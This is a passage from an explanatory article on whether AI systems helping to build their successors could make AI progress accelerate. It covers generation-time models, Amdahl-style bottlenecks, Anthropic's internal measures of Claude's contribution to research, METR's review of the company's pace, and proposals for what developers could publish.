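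Ord argues that the equation becomes inaccurate earlier than people assume, because it treats improvement as continuous when it actually happens in rounds, with each AI system helping to build the next. He calls the length of each round the *generation time*. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite improvement. Growth can then be extremely fast and keep accelerating, but it can't reach infinity on a fixed date.

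For progress to become infinite in a finite time, the generation time must shrink towards zero, and fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into that time. Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. AI systems design faster computers and then run on them, so each generation takes half as long as the one before. If the generations take two years, one year, half a year and so on, infinitely many of them are over after four years. The size of the improvement in each generation hardly matters, because even small and shrinking gains make the total infinite as long as they add up without limit. If the generation time is fixed, no improvement per generation is large enough to make progress infinite in a finite time.

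Feedback loops in AI vary widely in length. Ord puts the loop at decades for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, months for improving pre-training, and seconds for changing the scaffolding around a model. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if the slower parts don't change.

Delays can matter long before growth would become infinite. Suppose that in the 17-month example, better algorithms add to the research workforce only when a new model replaces the old one, which happens every three months. After 18 months, algorithms would be about 18 times as efficient, compared with 16 times at today's steady pace. Progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast as at the start, and by then algorithms would have improved several hundred thousandfold, if that much improvement is possible.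 In this version, r is still greater than 1 and growth still accelerates, but an outsider would notice almost no acceleration for the first year and a half.

This version is too pessimistic in assuming that companies must wait for a new model. They can improve an existing one through post-training or run it more efficiently on the same chips. More efficient training also lets them reach a given capability with a shorter training run. Chan and colleagues mention such workarounds but say nobody knows how much they can help.

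Burtsev finds a similar limit. If each gain leads to another R times as large one development cycle later, and a cycle takes time τ, then gains can grow exponentially at a rate of at most (ln R)/τ, however much research the company does. With an R of 1.4 and a six-month cycle, they could grow by at most 40 percent every six months. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise R.

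Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning. These reports would usefully complement estimates of r. He also warns that measuring returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because low returns at one stage can be followed by high returns at another. Small errors matter a great deal near the threshold. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency returns 6 percent below the central estimate would be enough to prevent an explosion, and nobody can currently measure those returns anywhere near that accurately.

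### Bursts that run out

The returns can change as algorithms improve, so Cunningham and colleagues treat acceleration as something that can start and stop. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the speed of further improvement directly, either slowing it because the remaining ideas are harder to find or raising it because new ideas build on earlier ones. They also raise it indirectly, by making AI systems more capable and so better at research. Progress accelerates as long as a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the speed of improvement, dA/dt, by more than 1 percent when these effects are combined.

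Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct effect is zero and a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes AI systems 0.8 percent more capable. If each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up improvement by 1.5 percent, the combined effect is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 percent, and progress accelerates. Later, the AI systems produce more ideas than the company can test, so each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up improvement by only 1.1 percent. The combined effect falls to 0.88 percent, and growth begins to slow even though the AI systems are still improving. A shortage of good training data or human judgement could slow growth in the same way.

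A burst can also end because AI is good at improving only some kinds of algorithm. Today's systems do best when they can try many changes and get a quick, reliable score, as when making code run faster. They may be much less useful for inventing a new way to train models, where it can take months to show that a good idea works.

Suppose half of a company's usual threefold annual gain comes from faster code and half from better learning methods, each contributing a factor of about 1.7. AI then speeds up the work on code tenfold but doesn't help with the learning methods. Overall progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. But if the code already uses half of what the chips can do, it can become at most twice as fast. The AI systems reach that limit in about six weeks. After that, only the learning methods can still improve, and overall progress falls to half its original pace.

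Over the whole first year, algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient instead of three. After two years they are six times as efficient, the same as they would have been without AI, because AI only brought forward gains in code that human engineers would have used up by then. Someone who extrapolated from progress during those six weeks would have greatly overestimated later progress.

If AI kept moving on to new kinds of research work before the gains from the old ones ran out, a series of short bursts of progress could add up to a long acceleration. Whether the gains last therefore depends partly on how quickly AI takes over the remaining research tasks, so a single measurement of how much it speeds up coding can't settle the question.

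Even with full automation, gains must end at some point. Burtsev models this by making improvement harder as a method approaches the best it can achieve, so progress eventually stops compounding even if AI systems remain just as useful to research. A new scientific approach could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration. Chan and colleagues also expect physical limits to bring r below 1 eventually, but say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

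Ord describes a path he considers plausible, in which progress goes through four phases. At first, human researchers drive steady exponential growth. As AI takes over, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, progress levels off as algorithms approach their limits. The growth rate rises only in the second phase, but most of the improvement could come in the third, when the rate is high and steady.

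## What AI systems have added to AI research so far

Most of what outsiders know about AI's contribution to AI research comes from Anthropic, whose best-known figures are about code. Anthropic's AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

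In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's usual work.

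Surveys are a more direct way to estimate productivity. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce on the same kinds of projects without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR's survey of technical workers, published in May, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below four times, and a 2025 study of experienced open-source developers found that AI tools made them less productive.

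Anthropic's newest measure covers research as well as code. Campbell (2026) reported the result in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises. By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, but it did none of the work entirely on its own.

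The index measures who does the work, but not how much sooner it gets done. Using one Claude model to rate another could also introduce errors that both models share. Chan and colleagues quote broader claims from OpenAI, which says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and from Google, which says the same of almost all its coding and technical design. Neither claim includes an estimate of how much faster research has become.

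### Why faster coding may barely speed up research

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on coding and 50 on choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, it takes 5 days and the whole project takes 55. The team can then finish about 1.8 times as many projects in the same time. Even if the coding took no time, the team could finish only twice as many.

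The gain is smaller still if experiments take as long as before. Suppose experiments take 30 of the 100 days, and coding takes half of the other 70. Coding ten times as fast then shortens the project to 68.5 days, so the team works about 1.5 times as fast. The table gives the overall speed-up in this and similar cases.

| Work that AI makes ten times as fast | No time spent on experiments | Experiments take 30% of the time | Experiments take 60% of the time |
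|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human work | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 90 percent of the human work | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| All of the human work | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

According to Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the parts of a process that haven't become faster limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic has already run into this limit because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Researchers can make up for some of the time experiments take by working on a second project while they run, but only if their company has enough chips for both projects.

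The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a more general result. In his model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and can move money from tasks that AI has made cheap to those that still hold it back. If AI becomes m times as productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, progress speeds up by a factor of:

(1 − s(1 − m^(−(1−σ))))^(−1/(1−σ))

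As in Tadepalli's model, σ measures how readily one research task can replace another. If σ is zero, the laboratory needs every task in fixed proportions, and the formula gives the same 1.8 for a tenfold gain on half of the work. If σ is 0.5, it gives 2.3, because doing more of the tasks that were sped up can make up for doing less of the others. Jones cites his own earlier study, which estimated σ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The median was about 0.5, and σ seemed to be below 1 in every field. But that study compared teams of people with different abilities, so its estimates may not apply to teams that include AI.

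If AI became infinitely productive at its tasks, the speed-up would reach (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)). With σ at 0.5 and s at a third, roughly the non-labour share of research spending in the wider economy, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Taking over more kinds of work makes a much larger difference. In Jones's example, infinitely productive AI would make progress four times as fast if it took over a quarter of the tasks people still do, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90 percent. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over about half of the tasks, however good it was at them.

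At an AI company, experiments may be the largest part of research spending. If AI did all the researchers' work for free, and salaries had been a third of the budget, Jones's formula would again give a limit of 2.25. But this assumes that the company spends the savings on more experiments. If it can't buy more chips, the limit falls to 1.5, the same as in the earlier table of research effort for this σ and compute weight.

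By the same reasoning, if Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, Anthropic's research would be about 1.35 times as fast with σ at zero, or 1.8 times as fast with σ at 0.5. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller because it doesn't work instantly.

### Tests of research agents

Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and tests how much faster the new model can make it run while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up for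 real training. But the comparison between models is fair, since they all started from the same code.

Anthropic gave agents more freedom in another test, asking them to work out how a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The comparison isn't quite fair, because two people work far fewer than 800 hours in a week. As in other cases, the agents' success at small scale didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

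METR ran a more informative test of how much agents can do on a budget. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, and METR counted the cost of running them and of the chips for their experiments. METR also interviewed people who had made earlier improvements, and estimated that each 1 percent of speed-up costs about $2,500 of human labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found their first improvements for much less than that, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. At the human rate, $25,000 would buy a speed-up of about 10 percent, but an agent with that budget would have achieved little more than it had after the first few thousand dollars.

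This test suggests that a company can't yet replace its researchers just by spending more on agents. But the agents' results come from a single run on one task. METR also doesn't seem to have established whether the agents ran out of ideas or needed more experiments to find good ones, and more chips would have helped only in the second case.

To test research taste, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues include this among the best evidence for acceleration, but picking moments when the human choice was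 poor made the models look better. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The trend suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but these models were still far from matching good researchers at their best.

Agents are also still weak at some ordinary research work. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. Such failures could matter a lot if a person has to find the fault before anyone can run the next experiment.

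### Anthropic's overall pace

METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research to measure how much faster the company's models were improving, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI.

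Algorithmic progress may have sped up more than the index did. If half of the earlier growth in scores came from larger training runs, and that half continued at its old rate, the other half would need to have become 2.8 times as fast. But a faster rise in benchmark scores may overstate the improvement in AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate first on tasks with clear scores, such as coding and mathematics, and be slower on work that is harder to measure.

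Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The gap between 12 times and 1.9 times is what one would expect if faster work by staff speeds up only part of the process. The guesses described earlier of how much faster staff would have to work to double AI progress ranged from five to 40 times. However, the figure of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews and describes the newest model, whereas the figure of 1.9 covers a whole year.

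METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This is some evidence that a shortage of chips was not about to stop the gains. It isn't evidence about what would happen with a fixed supply, because Anthropic was still adding computing power for experiments and for the agents themselves.

Anthropic invited METR to do the review and kept much of the evidence secret. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

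### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Progress at Anthropic could double in speed and still depend on a growing staff and more chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI's contribution is large enough to keep progress accelerating without them. They measure capability in points on the ECI, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Progress accelerates by itself if:

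return to research × rise in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set r, the return to research, at 1 because they assume that algorithms and research effort both triple each year.

The third term comes from the relationship between models' training compute and their scores. Scores rise by about 6.5 points with each 2.7-fold increase in compute (one unit of the natural logarithm). Assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, a threefold improvement in algorithms adds about 7.1 points.

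The middle term is the hardest to measure, so they calculate how large it would have to be. After a threefold improvement in algorithms, further progress takes three times as much research effort. Without more staff or chips, all of the added effort would have to come from the extra 7.1 points, so each point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent (nearer 17 percent if the gains compound).

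For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI didn't make researchers more productive at that time and that it now makes them four times as productive, as the staff poll suggested. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. At that rate, a gain of 7.1 points would less than double research effort, so progress would slow without more staff or chips.

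This is a useful way to set out the problem, but the numbers are weak. In a research note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The table shows how changing one value would affect the threshold and the observed gain.

| Change | Gain needed per point | Gain observed per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
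| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% |
| Research effort grows fourfold a year | 19% | 9% |
| Each 2.7-fold gain adds 4 points, not 6.5 | 25% | 9% |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Only a third of research effort comes from staff (σ = 1) | 15% | 3% |

The observed gain is above the threshold only in the second row, and that row's values don't fit together well. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and each 2.7-fold gain added 6.5 points, better algorithms alone would add about 15 points a year. Opus 4.8 was only 16 points ahead of a model released more than a year earlier, and some of that lead probably came from larger training runs. So if algorithms improve tenfold a year, each 2.7-fold gain probably adds fewer than 6.5 points, which raises the threshold again.

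This weakness suggests a simpler test. The gain needed per point equals the yearly growth of research effort divided by the number of points that better algorithms add in a year. Analysts could therefore estimate this threshold without knowing how fast algorithms improve, if they could separate the points due to algorithms from those due to larger training runs. Research effort has probably grown faster since the period the estimate is based on, because companies now spend far more on running agents, and faster growth would raise the threshold.

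The figure of 6.5 may also be too high. Larger models tend to be newer and to use better methods, so some of the apparent effect of compute may come from algorithms. Another problem is that some algorithms help mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop raising capability once they get too far ahead of the compute available for training. But they also suggest that researchers found methods suited to large models because compute was growing, and that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that work well in smaller training runs.

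The estimate of 9 percent is probably too high for the period as a whole. Research effort depends on experiments as well as staff output, so quadrupling staff output doesn't quadruple research effort. Staff have also been running many more agents, not just better ones, and a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep increasing the number of agents in the same way.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the middle term in a second way and get a lower result. If research spending is divided efficiently, the gain per point equals the share of spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by the effect of one point on the quality of their work. That effect is 0.15 to 0.3 in logarithms, based on the earlier estimates of 16 to 35 percent a point. Even with the highest estimate, AI researchers would have to account for about half of all research spending for the gain to reach 15 percent,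 and with the lowest it could not reach 15 percent at any share. But the data come from a 2023 study of much simpler systems.

The average over 16 points also understates the recent gains, because the early models helped little and the recent ones help much more. If Anthropic's staff really were twice as productive with the best internal model as with Mythos 5, and if research effort also doubled, the gain would meet the 15 percent threshold as long as the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart. Both assumptions are doubtful, especially the doubling of research effort. Still, Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that AI progress could soon start to sustain its own acceleration.

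In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. ECI scores rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so METR's later finding suggests that, in a year, Anthropic's effective compute went from growing at the old rate to growing about 1.9 times as fast. The forecasts therefore look too low, at least for Anthropic. But growth in computing power could still slow. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

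### What developers could publish

The most useful missing figure is how much more research gets done when AI becomes slightly more capable. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial in which a company gives some research teams its newest model and others an older one. The effect of a one-point difference between the models would be too small to detect, but a five-point difference should produce a clear result. At the threshold, teams with the better model would do about 2.2 times as much research as the others, compared with about 1.5 times at 9 percent a point. The company would have to measure improvements to AI models rather than lines of code, and give every team the same compute for experiments.

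Developers could also run agents on problems from training their own large models, and publish how much progress agents, people, and the two working together made with different budgets. This would show whether agents stop improving as early as they did in the NanoGPT test.

Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how much compute went into training models released since 2024. With results at several scales, analysts could estimate how much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and how much depended on larger training runs. To measure growth in research effort, they would need total research spending, adjusted for changes in wages and chip prices, and headcounts that separate researchers from engineers and junior from senior staff. Figures on how many technical advances came from AI would show whether agents are producing the ideas or only carrying them out.

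Anthropic redacted METR's report partly because details of what was speeding up its research would be commercially valuable and could help others go faster. That concern is reasonable for particular methods, but much less so for totals and ratios, such as the share of research spending used to run agents. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should consider requiring companies to report such figures to them and to independent auditors. Current rules either leave out much of the AI research that companies do internally or don't specify which figures companies must report.
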